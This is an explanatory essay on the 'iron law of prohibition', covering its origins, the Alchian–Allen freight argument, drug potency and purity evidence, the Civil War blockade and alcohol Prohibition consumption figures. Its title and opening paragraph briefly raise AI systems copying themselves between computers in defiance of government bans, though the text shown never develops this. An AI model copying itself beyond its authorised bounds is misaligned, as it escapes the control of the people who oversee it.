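# The iron law of prohibition: does enforcement favor concentrated, easily hidden goods, and would it do so for self-copying AI?

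## What does the iron law of prohibition say?

The iron law of prohibition is the claim that the more intensely a ban is enforced, the more potent the banned product becomes. It comes from arguments over drug policy, where people mostly use it to explain shifts from beer to spirits under American alcohol Prohibition (1920–33), from opium to heroin, from powder cocaine to crack and, in the past decade or so, from heroin to the synthetic opioid fentanyl. Someone who sells an illegal good has to hide it, and a small package is easier to hide than a large one, so a seller under pressure will favor whatever packs the most effect into the least space. This reasoning doesn't depend on chemistry, so if it is sound, it should also hold for other contraband, and perhaps even for AI systems if governments try to stop them from copying themselves between computers.

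### From a magazine article to a congressional hearing

Richard Cowan coined the phrase "iron law of prohibition" in "How the Narcs Created Crack", a *National Review* article of December 5, 1986. Cowan, who later headed NORML, an American group that campaigns for looser marijuana laws, blamed drug enforcement for crack, a smokable form of cocaine that was then new. Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* quotes his law as "the more intense the law enforcement, the more potent the drugs will become." A shorter version, also from Cowan, is "the harder the enforcement, the harder the drugs."

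Cowan based the law on a single motive, the wish to carry as little bulk as possible, and thought that buyers shared it with smugglers. In the passages reproduced in Filter's *Infographic*, Cowan writes that "tiny pieces of crack are easier to carry than cocaine powder" and that strong drugs are as convenient for users as for suppliers. Synthetic substitutes for heroin, some a thousand times as potent, already existed in 1986, and Cowan expected the market to move toward them.

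The economics came from Mark Thornton, an economist of the Austrian school, who recalls in Mises Wire's *Want to Make Drugs Less Lethal?* that the idea began as a paper for a graduate class in the mid-1980s and that Cowan named the effect afterwards. The paper applied to illegal drugs the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same fixed cost to a cheap and an expensive version of a good makes the expensive one relatively cheaper. A footnote in Thornton's 1991 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists a 1986 Auburn University working paper called "The Potency of Illegal Drugs", which is consistent with Thornton's account. But Cowan's article also appeared in 1986, and Thornton's account is the only evidence of which came first.

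The *Journal of Political Economy* twice asked Thornton to revise the paper but never accepted it. It became a chapter of Thornton's 1991 book, *The Economics of Prohibition*, and the *Journal of Drug Issues* published a version in 1998. According to the table of contents on Mises Wiki, the chapter included "a simple test" on marijuana that compared the federal budget for drug enforcement from 1973 to 1984 with the drug's average potency over the same years. Both rose, but that is weak evidence, because anything else that grew over those years would fit the potency figures about as well. Henderson, reviewing the book for the *Cato Journal*, accepted the theory as standard economics but complained that Thornton's alcohol data measured spending rather than the quantities needed to support the argument.

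Thornton also widened the claim in the Cato paper, writing that under a ban, drugs and drinks become more potent, vary more in potency, and contain unknown or dangerous adulterants. These predictions can conflict, since an adulterant that only adds bulk makes a drug weaker. Anyone who holds all three can count both strong and weak samples as confirmation. Variability may matter most for health. Jennifer Carroll, a medical anthropologist at North Carolina State University, told Undark that overdose deaths come less from potency itself than from users' inability to judge a dose.

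Leo Beletsky and Corey Davis brought the law into public health in 2017 with a short article in the *International Journal of Drug Policy*. They argued that pressure on supply had pushed the American opioid market toward ever more compact drugs. Davis later said that the paper came together rather quickly and that its analyses were not particularly nuanced, but other authors cited it more than 200 times in six years. In March 2023, Jeffrey Singer, a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, recited a version of the law's short form to a House subcommittee. Representative Troy Nehls, a former law enforcement officer, answered with the case of a courier caught with 10,000 fentanyl tablets. Should the police have let those through? That is a serious question, but it doesn't count against the law, because a seizure can save lives and still give the next courier a reason to carry something smaller.

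### Potency, purity and compactness

Much of the quarrel over the law comes from treating three properties of a drug as one.

Potency is how strong an effect a given weight of the active substance has. Fentanyl is about 50 times as potent as heroin, according to a Cato Institute briefing on the overdose crisis, so one milligram of fentanyl has about the same effect as 50 milligrams of heroin.

Purity is the share of a product's weight that is the active substance. Jonathan Caulkins, who studies drug markets at Carnegie Mellon University, told Undark that much of the fentanyl entering the United States comes as pills that weigh 120 milligrams and contain about two milligrams of the drug, which makes their purity under 2 percent.

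Compactness is the number of doses, or the amount of value, per unit of volume or weight. One pound of pure fentanyl is enough for 200,000 pills, according to Caulkins and Humphreys (2023) in *New Drugs, Old Misery*.

The number of doses in a gram of product equals its purity divided by the weight, in grams, of pure drug in one dose, and a more potent drug needs a smaller dose. A smuggler can therefore make a product more compact by choosing a stronger drug or diluting it less. Dilution can easily cancel the gain from a stronger drug. A gram of pure fentanyl holds 500 doses of two milligrams, while a gram of finished pills holds about eight doses. If fentanyl is 50 times as strong as heroin, the two milligrams in a pill match about 100 milligrams of pure heroin, so the pill weighs slightly more than the pure heroin it replaces.

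Caulkins takes this as evidence against the law, because if Mexican trafficking organizations cared about the extra bulk, they would press their pills north of the border. A defender of the law could reply that a pound of fentanyl turned into pills still weighs only about 24 kilograms, which fits in the trunk of a car, and that below some size further shrinkage is worth very little. That reply is fair, but it implies that the incentive to make goods more compact can run out, which contradicts a law under which harder enforcement always brings stronger drugs.

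Only compactness bears directly on hiding things, but Cowan's sentence is about potency, and the usual examples mix all three properties. Whisky is roughly eight times as strong as beer and so much easier to stash, as Scientific American notes, but the active substance in both is ethanol, so strictly speaking they differ in purity. Cannabis "potency" is also a measure of purity, since researchers use the word to mean the percentage of THC, the main psychoactive compound. *Stronger the Drug Laws, The Stronger the Drugs* (Perry, 2009), an economics blog post, groups under a single principle a more than twofold rise in the strength of marijuana since 1983, a similar rise in the purity of powder cocaine, and the replacement of opium by heroin. The first two are changes in purity, while heroin was a new and more potent substance.

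The distinction between purity and potency matters for any test of the law, because enforcement could move them in opposite directions. If enforcement reduces supply, importers might switch to a stronger drug and street dealers might dilute it.

### A strong, a moderate and a narrow version

People also use the one name for claims of very different strength.

Under the strong version of the law, enforcement always raises potency. Cowan stated it without qualification, and some advocates sound just as certain. In a Cato Institute post, Singer describes the shift from diverted pain pills to heroin, then to fentanyl and its newer relatives, and calls each step the "predictable result" of enforcement. The Advocates' guide to winning arguments, *How to Prove the Drug War Is Futile and Self-Defeating*, warns that the drug war will "inevitably" bring stronger drugs. Critics usually attack this version.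 Caulkins and Humphreys take the law to mean that prohibition always increases potency, and they counter it with the example of cannabis, which grew much stronger as American states legalized it. Keith Humphreys, a professor of psychiatry at Stanford University, insists that anything called an iron law "has to hold everywhere."

Most researchers who defend the law hold a milder version of it, that enforcement tends to raise potency, other things being equal. Beletsky told the podcast Crackdown, in *Episode 34*, that the rule of thumb holds but that "it is not an ironclad law." Davis calls it a common-sense observation and denies having claimed that prohibition is the only thing driving potency. Peter Reuter, a professor of public policy and criminology at the University of Maryland, dislikes the name and finds the idea too simple, but thinks it captures a real pattern. He points out that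 fentanyl spread across North America even though users at first showed little demand for it. This suggests that suppliers drove the spread, but it doesn't show whether they wanted fentanyl because it was easy to hide or because it was cheap to make.

Thornton belongs here too, at least in later writing. In the Mises Wire article, Thornton expects legal cannabis to become weaker, or at least to stop getting stronger, other things being equal, and responds to contrary reports by warning that "data does not a theory make." The warning is reasonable for a market halfway between illegal and legal. But the claim has to specify which other things must be equal, or no result could count against it.

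In its narrow version, the law claims only that enforcement makes compact goods relatively more appealing to smugglers. It leaves open what buyers end up with. Sarah Mars, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, comes close to this position. Mars grants that a more potent drug fits more doses into a container that is easier to ship and conceal, but says that potency alone cannot account for fentanyl, which also needs no poppy fields, costs less to produce and looks like any other white powder. The Cato Institute briefing starts from the narrow version as well, with the familiar case of football fans who sneak in a flask of liquor and leave the 12-pack of beer at home. It then concludes that this preference is almost the entire reason for fentanyl's place in the American drug supply. The example doesn't support that conclusion, because it shows only what a person with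 something to hide would rather carry and leaves out production costs, which also changed when traffickers moved from heroin to fentanyl.

Two of the critics reject the moderate version of the law as well as the strong one. Humphreys told Undark that the law is an "opinion with no empirical foundation" and that rising potency has never had anything to do with prohibition. Caulkins called it "bogus". Caulkins has the better argument against the moderate version, which is that strict enforcement sometimes brings high prices and lower purity, so a writer can make that version look well supported by choosing the right cases. Humphreys relies more on legal products that grew stronger, such as cigarettes with enriched nicotine and the high-dose opioid painkillers of the 1990s. Those cases prove that potency can rise without a ban, but not that a ban has no effect of its own.

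Humphreys argues that profit drives potency. The Hill's *‘Narconomics,’ not prohibition, is behind the rise in synthetic drugs* (2025) makes the same case, but it describes traffickers as trying to minimize risk as well as maximize profit, and much of their risk comes from the police. Both sides agree that traffickers are motivated by profit. They disagree about how much traffickers save by having less to hide, compared with what they save by selling a drug that is cheaper to make.

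### Evidence that would separate the versions

One well-documented case in which enforcement rose and the product did not get stronger would be enough to refute the strong version. *Organised crime and the efforts to combat it* describes one candidate, a "prohibition ratchet" in which dealers stretch a scarce drug with adulterants during a shortage and keep doing so after supply recovers. A defender might reply that this concerns purity, not potency. Fentanyl's early history is harder to reconcile with the strong version. Chemists first made it in 1959, and its economic advantage over heroin was known by the 1970s, yet it did not become a serious problem in the illegal market until around 2015. Caulkins and Humphreys credit the delay to law enforcement, which shut down several earlier outbreaks. If they are right, enforcement kept a more potent drug off the market for decades.

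The moderate version allows for exceptions, so a single case cannot settle it. Testing it requires comparing similar markets under different levels of enforcement, or one market before and after a sudden change in enforcement, with demand and production methods roughly constant. The change in enforcement has to come before any change in potency. Tests should include relaxations as well as crackdowns, though Caulkins notes that few banned drugs have ever become legal and regulated. Researchers should choose the cases before they look at the results, because otherwise they have no good answer to the charge of cherry-picking.

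Even a clear rise in potency after a ban would not establish the narrow version, because a ban can also push buyers to a stronger product that was already on sale. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, a study of British drug deaths, reports that after a broad ban on new synthetic drugs, users of the banned stimulants appear to have gone back to cocaine, which then turned up in many more deaths. Some of the banned stimulants may have been less lethal than cocaine. Researchers call this kind of shift the "potency paradox". It fits the moderate version loosely, but the explanation has nothing to do with bulk.

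Testing the narrow version requires evidence about smuggling itself. A test would check whether bulky goods rise in price faster than compact ones as inspections increase, whether the shift toward compact goods is larger on guarded routes than among producers who live near their customers, and whether traffickers dilute drugs before or after the border. Street samples are poor evidence for this, because a dealer may have cut the drug after it passed the last checkpoint.

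## Why would enforcement favor concentrated goods?

The economic argument behind the iron law is about freight charges, and it applies to coffee and apples as much as to heroin. Adding the same charge to two grades of a good makes the better grade cheaper relative to the other. The Alchian-Allen effect, first published by Armen Alchian and William Allen in their 1964 textbook *University Economics*, predicts that people will then buy relatively more of the better grade.

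### How a fixed cost changes relative prices

Let pH be the price of the high grade and pL the price of the low grade, with pH above pL. A cost of t on each unit of either grade changes the ratio of the two prices from pH/pL to

(pH + t)/(pL + t) = 1 + (pH − pL)/(pL + t)

The price difference, pH − pL, stays the same while the denominator grows with t, so the ratio falls toward 1 as t rises.

Suppose good coffee beans cost $3 a pound and poor ones $1.50. Someone who buys a pound of good beans gives up two pounds of poor ones. Shipping at $1 a pound raises the prices to $4 and $2.50, so the same buyer now gives up only 1.6 pounds. Both kinds cost more, but good beans have become cheaper relative to poor ones.

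Adding the same charge to good and poor versions of a product makes the good version relatively cheaper, so people buy a higher proportion of it. In 1975 a reader asked the *Seattle Times* why the apples in local shops were so small and old-looking. *Shipping the Good Apples Out* (Borcherding and Silberberg, 1978) reprints an economist's reply, which explained that a poor apple costs as much to ship east as a good one, so people in the East eat a higher proportion of good ones. Borcherding and Silberberg suggest that restaurants buy most of the top-grade beef for a similar reason, since diners have to pay for the cooks and waiters whatever the grade.

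For contraband, t is the cost of not getting caught. Suppose that hiding and moving illegal drink costs $1 a gallon, regardless of its strength. A smuggler has to move 20 gallons of beer at 5 percent alcohol to deliver one gallon of pure alcohol, which adds $20 to its cost. With whiskey at 50 percent, two gallons are enough, which adds $2. If beer sold for $5 a gallon before the ban and whiskey for $50, pure alcohol cost $100 a gallon in either form. After the ban, it costs $120 as beer and $102 as whiskey. If hiding and moving a gallon of drink costs $20 instead of $1, pure alcohol costs $500 as beer and $140 as whiskey.

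More generally, if a gallon or a kilogram of a product holds d doses and costs t to hide, hiding it adds t/d to the cost of each dose. Doubling the number of doses in the same amount therefore halves the added cost per dose.

Henderson explains the point to noneconomists with the saying that you might as well be hanged for a sheep as for a lamb. In the Mises Wire article, Thornton treats the risk of punishment as the fixed cost and adds it to the price of both low-potency and high-potency cannabis. Removing that cost should restore the weaker product's old price advantage, which is why Thornton expects legal cannabis to get weaker.

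### Enforcement as a cost that sellers pass on

All this assumes that enforcement acts like a shipping charge. The standard explanation of why it might comes from "Risks and Prices" (1986), by Peter Reuter and the drug policy researcher Mark Kleiman. Caulkins and Reuter describe enforcement in this model as "almost like a tax" in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (2010). Dealers want to make money, so they pass their costs on to customers. If the police seize a third of all drugs every year, traffickers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume, and the users pay for the lost half kilogram.

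Dealers also want extra money for risking arrest or violence from other criminals, just as miners and deep-sea divers earn more than people who do comparable work in safety. Caulkins and Reuter imagine dealers who would each demand $500,000 to serve a prison term and who have a 50 percent chance of serving it. The model implies that each will want an extra $250,000 for taking the risk. Half will then collect the money and stay free, and the other half will go to prison for half of what they would have demanded to serve the term. Aziani (2026), in *On Reuter’s Contribution to Drug Policy Debate*, calls enforcement a "stochastic tax" for this reason.

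Cocaine shows how large these costs can be. A kilogram cost less than $1,500 in Colombia and about $15,000 on arrival in Miami, although FedEx would carry a kilogram of a legal good from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50. Caulkins and Reuter attribute the increase of roughly $13,500 to prohibition. In their breakdown of cocaine's retail price in 1990, the wholesale price in Colombia accounted for 1 percent, importing for 12 percent, compensation for the risk of prison for 24 percent and compensation for physical danger for 33 percent. Jeffrey Miron concludes in *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices* that bans make cocaine and heroin substantially more expensive, but less so than earlier research suggested. He compares the two drugs' markup from farm to retail sale with the markup on legal goods, which can also run to hundreds of times the farm price.

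Enforcement affects bulky drugs more because a pound of marijuana is worth far less than a pound of cocaine, so a given cost per pound is a larger fraction of marijuana's price. *Sealing the Borders* (Reuter, Crawford and Cave, 1988), a study for the US Department of Defense, simulated smugglers who could choose among eleven routes into the United States. When the interception rate rose from 20 to 50 percent on five routes, the cost of smuggling rose by 38 percent for cocaine and 83 percent for marijuana. With ten routes at the higher rate, consumption fell by 25 percent for cocaine and 60 percent for marijuana.

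The difference arose because replacing lost drugs is a smaller part of a marijuana smuggler's costs. More of the money goes on boats, crews and pay for risk, and under the simulation's assumptions, pay for risk rises faster than the risk itself. The numbers are rough because they depend on many estimates based on judgment, and the model left out marijuana grown in the United States.

That omission matters because real marijuana smugglers had another way to deal with bulk. When the Coast Guard went after boats from Colombia, the trade seems to have shifted to marijuana from Mexico and from American growers. If a drug grows almost anywhere, traffickers can shorten the journey instead of shrinking the cargo.

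### When the argument holds

Enforcement favors concentrated goods only if the cost it adds depends on weight or volume. If the cost is a fixed percentage of a good's value, the prices of the strong and weak versions rise in proportion and their ratio stays the same. If the cost is the same for every dose, a seller gains nothing by packing doses closer together. Similarly, a cannabis tax per ounce favors strong cannabis, while a tax per milligram of THC doesn't.

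A cost based on value can partly offset the effect of a cost based on weight. Adding a 50 percent tariff on the coffee to the $1 for shipping makes the prices $5.50 and $3.25, which brings the ratio back up from 1.6 to about 1.7. Hummels and Skiba's *Shipping the Good Apples Out?* found both effects in data on legal trade. Within a narrow class of goods, exporters charged higher prices to destinations with high shipping costs and lower prices to destinations with high tariffs. The higher prices suggest that exporters sent better goods to the destinations with high shipping costs.

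Many of the expenses and penalties a drug smuggler faces depend on weight. Reuter and Caulkins, in *Purity, price and production*, give the example of a corrupt airport official who charges $5,000 a kilogram and cannot test what is in the bag. That bribe comes to $10,000 per pure kilogram if the drug is 50 percent pure, and about $5,600 if it is 90 percent pure. Pilots of small planes also charge by weight, and courts everywhere that Reuter and Caulkins know of set sentences by the gross weight of the powder. But a purer kilogram costs more to replace after a seizure, and employees and other dealers have more reason to steal it.

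It is an open question how much dealers' costs depend on a drug's weight, and how much on its value, at each stage of the trade. Caulkins and Reuter give the example of a kilogram of heroin that costs $50,000 at the border in El Paso and $500,000 in retail bags in Chicago. If better interdiction raises the border price to $75,000 and later dealers' costs depend on weight, they pass on only the extra $25,000, and the retail price rises by about 5 percent. If their costs depend on value, the retail price rises by 50 percent, to $750,000. Cocaine prices in the 1980s and early 1990s fitted the second pattern, but prices were falling at every level of the market, possibly for other reasons. Caulkins and David Boyum have speculated that weight matters more in wholesale trade and value matters more on the street. If they are right, the incentive to concentrate a drug is strongest for smugglers and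 weakest for the dealers who decide what users get.

The cost must also be large relative to the price of the good without it. With coffee at $300 and $150 a pound, $1 for shipping would barely change the ratio. Cocaine easily meets this condition, since growing and refining it are such a small part of the final price. But under the same formula, each added dollar changes the ratio less than the one before. If shipping the original coffee already costs $10 a pound, the ratio is 1.13, and an eleventh dollar lowers it only to 1.12. For a drug that has been illegal and heavily policed for decades, most of the change in relative prices may have happened long ago.

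Tougher enforcement may not raise t at all. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that an American cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet cocaine cost only a quarter as much. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, agree that prohibition itself keeps prices far above legal levels, but find little evidence that raising the risk of arrest, prison or seizure pushes them higher. It may be that dealers underestimate their sentences, that smuggling became more efficient, or that the arrest of violent dealers made the trade safer for the rest. Prices might have fallen further under lighter enforcement, as a defender of the iron law could argue, but the price data don't show the link between enforcement and cost that the moderate version of the law depends on.

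Buyers must also accept the stronger form, or someone must be able to turn it back into the weaker one. Nobody can make beer out of smuggled whiskey, so beer drinkers must switch drinks or go without. But dealers can dilute pure heroin to the strength their customers are used to, so smuggling it in concentrated form need not change what users inject. Borcherding and Silberberg's version of the argument assumes that the goods don't change on the way, for example by spoiling or ripening, and dilution violates that assumption.

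Buyers also have to be able to tell the grades apart, or they have no reason to pay more for the better one. A heroin wholesaler can't judge purity by looking, the way a grocer can judge an apple. Measuring it accurately takes a mass spectrometer, which is expensive and might attract the police, and many wholesalers apparently rely on having someone try the drug. Reuter and Caulkins count perhaps eight links between a refiner in Afghanistan and a user in London. Only the user finds out that the heroin is weak, without knowing who diluted it.

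This may partly explain why heroin is often shipped in a more diluted form than the freight argument would predict. In Turkish seizures from 1999 to 2003, average purity never rose much above 50 percent, even for shipments of more than 10 kilograms. At 50 percent, a smuggler has to hide two kilograms of powder to deliver one kilogram of heroin. In Germany in 2002, only 41 percent of seizures above 100 grams were more than 20 percent pure. Seizures aren't a random sample, since bulky shipments are easier to find, but many result from investigations of particular people, so Reuter and Caulkins suspect the bias is slight. They treat the low purity as a puzzle and tentatively explain it by saying that drug markets attract unusual people and give them very poor feedback about quality.

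### From relative prices to what people buy

Even if all these conditions hold, consumption doesn't have to follow relative prices, an objection John Gould and Joel Segall made in 1969. A shipping charge makes both grades of coffee more expensive compared with everything else, so some people will switch to tea. If most of them drank good coffee, the proportion of good beans could fall.

Gould and Segall also asked why, if the best goods get shipped out, people drive to the country for fresh produce and to Maine for lobster. Borcherding and Silberberg have a neat answer to that. The trip is itself a transport cost, and it costs the traveler the same whether the lobster is good or bad, so tourists in Maine should eat better lobsters than the locals do. On the theoretical point they concede that Gould and Segall are right. With two grades and a third good, O, which represents everything else,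 an increase in t raises consumption of the high grade relative to the low grade only if this sum is positive:

(εHH − εLH)(1/pH − 1/pL) + (εLO − εHO)/pL

Each ε is the percentage change in purchases of the first good in its label when the price of the second rises by 1 percent, with real income unchanged. The first term is positive whenever the two grades are substitutes. The second can have either sign, and is negative when the high grade competes more closely with everything else than the low grade does. The closer the two grades are as substitutes, the more the first term dominates, so Borcherding and Silberberg expect the effect to hold in the cases Alchian and Allen intended it for.

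Two purities of the same powder are close substitutes. Beer and whiskey are less clearly so, and marijuana and cocaine are poor substitutes because many people who use one would not accept the other. Bauman (2004), in *Shipping the Good Apples Out*, extends the theorem to any number of goods and offers an explanation that better fits goods that are not close substitutes, such as $5 and $500 wines. A charge of $1 a bottle raises the price of the $5 wine by 20 percent and that of the $500 wine by 0.2 percent, so sales of the cheap wine should fall more even if nobody ever chooses between the two.

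But then the average quality of wine goes up without anyone drinking better wine. Similarly, if a ban on alcohol made beer drinkers quit while whiskey drinkers carried on, the average drink would be stronger, and the statistics would appear to confirm the iron law even though no one had switched to anything stronger.

Borcherding and Silberberg hold income constant because a strong enough income effect can overturn almost any prediction about demand. The theorem doesn't cover the choices of a dependent user who spends most of their income on heroin, because a price rise makes that user much poorer.

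### Blockade runners in the American Civil War

The Union blockade of the Confederacy offers a test of the idea on goods other than drugs. In *The Union Blockade and Demoralization of the South*, Ekelund and Thornton (1992) argued that the blockade encouraged blockade runners to bring in luxuries while Confederate soldiers lacked food, clothing and ammunition, and that the resulting loss of morale contributed to the South's defeat. In a 2004 book, they named this shift toward luxuries the "Rhett Butler effect", after the blockade runner in *Gone with the Wind*. *Why Rhett Butler's Weed Is So Strong* (2013), an article from the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group, quotes their finding that as the blockade tightened, "the price of luxuries relative to necessities fell within the South."

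The mechanism is the same as in the coffee example. In *The Rhett Butler Effect*, a lecture on the war, Thornton says that shipowners replaced sails with engines to gain speed, and that running the blockade became more expensive as it became stricter. FEE's book review *Tariffs, Blockades, and Inflation* (2006) argues that because every voyage cost so much, it was more profitable to fill the hold with silk than with iron and machinery. The words "luxury" and "necessity" are a little misleading here, because the choice depends on a cargo's value relative to the space it takes up.

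The price evidence for this theory is weak. Thornton and Ekelund compared coffee with sugar and molasses, which are worth less for their bulk, and found that coffee became relatively cheaper until 1865. Surdam (2004), in *EH.Net review of Thornton and Ekelund*, is certain that they are right about what blockade runners preferred to carry but doubts that these prices prove it. Between January and February 1864, the combined index for sugar and molasses rose from 47 to 99, although the sugar index fell from 59 to 14 and the molasses index rose only from 36 to 59. An average can't be higher than both of its parts, so something is wrong with the figures. Another set of wartime prices shows sugar rising continually, which fits the theory better.

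Surdam also points out that steamers didn't normally carry bulky grain even in peacetime, so the move from sail to steam could have produced the same pattern. This objection seems weaker, because shippers used fast steamers to evade the blockade. Surdam notes that the steamers had inefficient cargo holds, and less usable space makes each cubic foot more expensive, which is the kind of cost the Alchian–Allen effect requires.

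A better rival explanation is that staples ran short because they became harder to move within the South. Surdam's own book on the naval war describes how the blockade disrupted trade within the region and how Southern railroads deteriorated. Much of the South's sugar came from Louisiana, so these problems could have raised the price of sugar relative to coffee regardless of what the ships were carrying.

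### What the argument implies for purity at retail

Blockade runners had no reason to water down silk, but drug dealers can dilute what they sell, and the freight argument therefore has only limited implications for the drugs that users buy. It does predict that:

- Smugglers will carry drugs at high purity, and any dilution will happen after the last checkpoint. The Turkish and German heroin seizures count against this.
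- Retail purity will rise if street dealers face tougher penalties based on gross weight and nothing else changes. The evidence so far points the other way. Reuter and Caulkins report that when the price of a pure gram goes up in a market, purity usually goes down, and that American dealers dilute heroin more than cocaine although heroin typically brings the harshest sentences.
- Retail strength will follow the strength of what smugglers carry when nobody can turn the product back into its weaker form, as with whiskey and beer.

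It does not predict:

- That a crackdown at the border will raise purity on the street, since dealers can add bulk once the drug is past the border.
- What happens in a sudden shortage, when dealers may stretch the supply they have.
- How pure a banned drug will be. In 2001 the average purity of heroin was 18.5 percent in Germany and 54 percent in the United Kingdom, and both countries banned it.
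- Whether purity will be steady from one purchase to the next.

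## Did alcohol Prohibition replace beer with spirits?

Beer and whiskey test the freight argument better than heroin does, because dealers can't dilute whiskey back into beer. If bootleggers cared mainly about bulk, Americans should have shifted from beer to spirits during Prohibition and back after it ended. The figures show that pattern, but the share of spirits rose mostly because people drank far less beer, and only slightly because they drank more spirits.

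National Prohibition took effect in January 1920 and banned making, selling or transporting drinks with more than 0.5 percent alcohol. Beer with 3.2 percent alcohol became legal in most of the country in April 1933, and national Prohibition ended that December.

### Prices

The best-known prices come from *Prohibition Still at Its Worst* (1928) by Irving Fisher, a Yale economist who campaigned for Prohibition. Thornton, in Mises Daily's *Prohibition and the Economists*, describes Fisher's scholarship on the subject as a thin cover for advocacy. Fisher's advocacy matters less when comparing beer and whiskey prices, because he wanted to show that drink of every kind had become too expensive for most families and had nothing to gain from exaggerating the price of beer relative to whiskey.

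Fisher's 1928 prices are averages of reports from 12 of the 25 regional officials who enforced the ban. His 1916 prices, except for lager, came from the advertised price lists of two New York stores. The price of a quart of lager rose from 10 cents to 80 cents, or 700 percent, although Fisher's table misprints the increase as 600 percent. Rye whiskey rose from $1.70 to $7 a quart, or about 310 percent, and gin from 95 cents to $5.90, or about 520 percent.

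Thornton's 1991 paper for the Cato Institute summarized the table as three price increases: more than 700 percent for beer, 433 percent for brandies and 270 percent for spirits. The brandy figure is mislabeled. Fisher's prices show an increase of only 290 percent for brandy, and 433 percent matches the average for brandy and three wines (port, sherry and claret). The 270 percent matches the average for five spirits, three of which have no 1916 price of their own in the table.

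By Thornton's averages, beer cost 8 times as much as before and spirits 3.7 times as much, so the price of beer relative to spirits slightly more than doubled. The result depends on the spirit. Beer became 1.9 times as expensive relative to rye, but only 1.3 times relative to gin.

Between 1916 and 1928, beer went from one of the cheapest ways to buy alcohol to one of the most expensive. At the strengths used in official statistics for the 1910s, 5 percent alcohol for beer and 45 percent for spirits, a quart of pure alcohol cost $2 as lager in 1916 and almost $4 as rye. In 1928 it cost about $16 in either form, but only about $7 as "White Mule", the cheapest bootleg whiskey on Fisher's list.

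The increases in lager and rye prices fit a mixture of two charges, in which everything costs nearly four times as much and each quart carries a further charge of about 40 cents. A flat charge on every quart, as in the coffee example, can't explain both increases, because lager went up by 70 cents a quart and rye by $5.30. A charge based only on value can't either, because lager rose by a much larger percentage. The calculation is only an illustration, and gin rose by more than it predicts, but it suggests that bulk was one of several costs that bootleggers passed on.

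### How much of each drink people consumed

No one recorded illegal sales, so historians mostly rely on the economist Clark Warburton's *The Economic Aspects of Prohibition* and the 1932 book it introduces. Warburton estimated consumption from sources of production, death rates and arrests for drunkenness. According to Levine and Reinarman's *From Prohibition to Regulation* (1991), he concluded that between 1911–14 and 1927–30, consumption per person fell by about 70 percent for beer and rose by about 65 percent for wine and 10 percent for spirits.

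These percentages start from very different quantities. According to the official series in Ohio State University's *U.S. Consumption of Beverage Alcohol*, the average American of drinking age in 1911–15 drank 1.48 gallons of pure alcohol a year as beer, 0.94 as spirits and 0.14 as wine. Applying Warburton's changes to these amounts would remove about one gallon of alcohol from beer and add less than a tenth of a gallon each from spirits and wine. The share of alcohol that came from spirits would rise from 37 percent to about 60 percent, and it would have reached 58 percent even if people had drunk no more spirits than before. So spirits became the main source of alcohol, but the increase in spirits made up for very little of the drop in beer.

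Estimates of the change in total drinking under Prohibition range from a fall of about half to a possible small rise. Aaron and Musto (1981), in *Alcohol and Public Policy*, cite the fall of about half as an outer limit, and *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* includes a small rise among the possibilities.

Hugh Fox, secretary of the United States Brewers' Association, estimated illegal beer production for the year to June 1926 from the supply of hops, in a calculation that Fisher summarizes. Fox started with about 41 million pounds of hops and subtracted exports, the hops in legal near beer (beer with almost no alcohol) and other uses, which left 22 million pounds. At three-quarters of a pound per barrel, that was enough for 29 million barrels, or about 910 million gallons.

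Hops suit this method because they have few uses apart from beer and their growers had no reason to hide them. But the comparison with earlier years is shaky. Fox put 910 million gallons at a little over a third of consumption in 1918, while Fisher's 1918 figure of 1.5 billion gallons would put it at about 60 percent.

Spirits consumption is much harder to estimate, since people can distill spirits from almost anything that contains sugar or starch. Fox assumed that the country had 200,000 small stills, each making ten gallons a week. That guess alone accounts for 104 million gallons a year, more than two-fifths of his total for spirits. Another fifth was industrial alcohol diverted by bootleggers, which Fox estimated at 50 million gallons a year. Officials' estimates of the amount diverted in 1925 ranged from 13 million to 60 million gallons. Fox concluded that Americans were drinking more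 than twice as much spirits as in 1918. This is far from Warburton's 10 percent, though Warburton's figure covers a different period.

Deaths from alcoholism fell from 5.8 per 100,000 people in 1916 to 1.0 in 1920, then rose to 4.0 by 1927, according to *Did Alcohol Prohibition Reduce Alcohol Consumption and Crime?* from the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy. Estimating drinking from these deaths requires assuming that a given amount of drinking causes a given number of deaths, which is doubtful for these years. Bootleg liquor could be poisonous, which would mean more deaths per gallon, and New York City's chief medical examiner believed that private doctors left alcoholism off death certificates more often under Prohibition than before.

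Alcohol-related deaths and arrests for drunkenness can serve as a check on total consumption, but even a perfect count of them wouldn't show whether people had been drinking beer or spirits. The split between drinks depends on production estimates, which are weakest for spirits. Warburton thought his own estimate for spirits might be too low. A historian whom Aaron and Musto quote calls Warburton's synthesis "conjectural", though E. M. Jellinek, a leading alcohol researcher, refined it in 1948.

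The fall in beer drinking is more certain than the rise in spirits. Fox represented brewers and wanted to show that Prohibition had failed, yet he also concluded that it had eliminated two-thirds of beer drinking. A union official told a Senate hearing in 1926 that he had found plenty of distilled liquor everywhere, "but seldom real beer." He wanted Congress to legalize beer, so he had a reason to complain of a shortage, but the estimates agree with him. A second estimate, which the Schaffer library reproduces, puts the rise in spirits at 12 percent. That is close to Warburton's figure, but an error of 10 or 20 percent in either direction would not be surprising.

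### The share of spirits before, during and after the ban

Levine and Reinarman combine historical estimates with Warburton's figures for beer and wine. The table gives gallons of pure alcohol per year for each person aged 15 and over. The share from spirits is calculated from the gallon figures.

| Year | Beer | Spirits | Wine | Share from spirits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 33% |
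| 1925 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 64% |
| 1930 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 1935 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 47% |
| 1940 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 38% |
| 1945 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 35% |

The reversal after 1933 is the best evidence that the ban contributed to the change, since a lasting shift in taste toward cocktails would not have faded so soon after repeal. The speed of the reversal is less clear, because the Ohio State series puts spirits at only 30 percent in 1934, rising to 40 percent in 1937. The 1934 figure is probably too low, because official statistics record only legal sales and some moonshiners kept producing after repeal.

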